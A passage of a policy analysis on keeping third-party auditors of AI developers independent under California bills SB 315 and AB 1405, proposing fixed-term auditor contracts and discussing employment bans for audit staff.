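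Requiring developers to rotate auditors would take fewer officials. US law makes the lead partner on a public company's financial audit step down after five years, and the EU generally requires large companies to change audit firms after ten. SB 315's audit provisions require neither. If a developer had to sign a five-year contract that it could neither cancel nor renew, the auditor would still receive its remaining fees after a harsh report in the second year. In the last section's example, this would eliminate the auditor's expected loss of $5 million from such a report.

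The auditor might still hope to sell the developer other services, such as security testing, and its employees might hope to work for the developer. A one-year ban on taking jobs with audited companies, which California abandoned, would have reduced the employees' temptation. The final version of AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while working on its audit, but they can apply as soon as the audit is finished.
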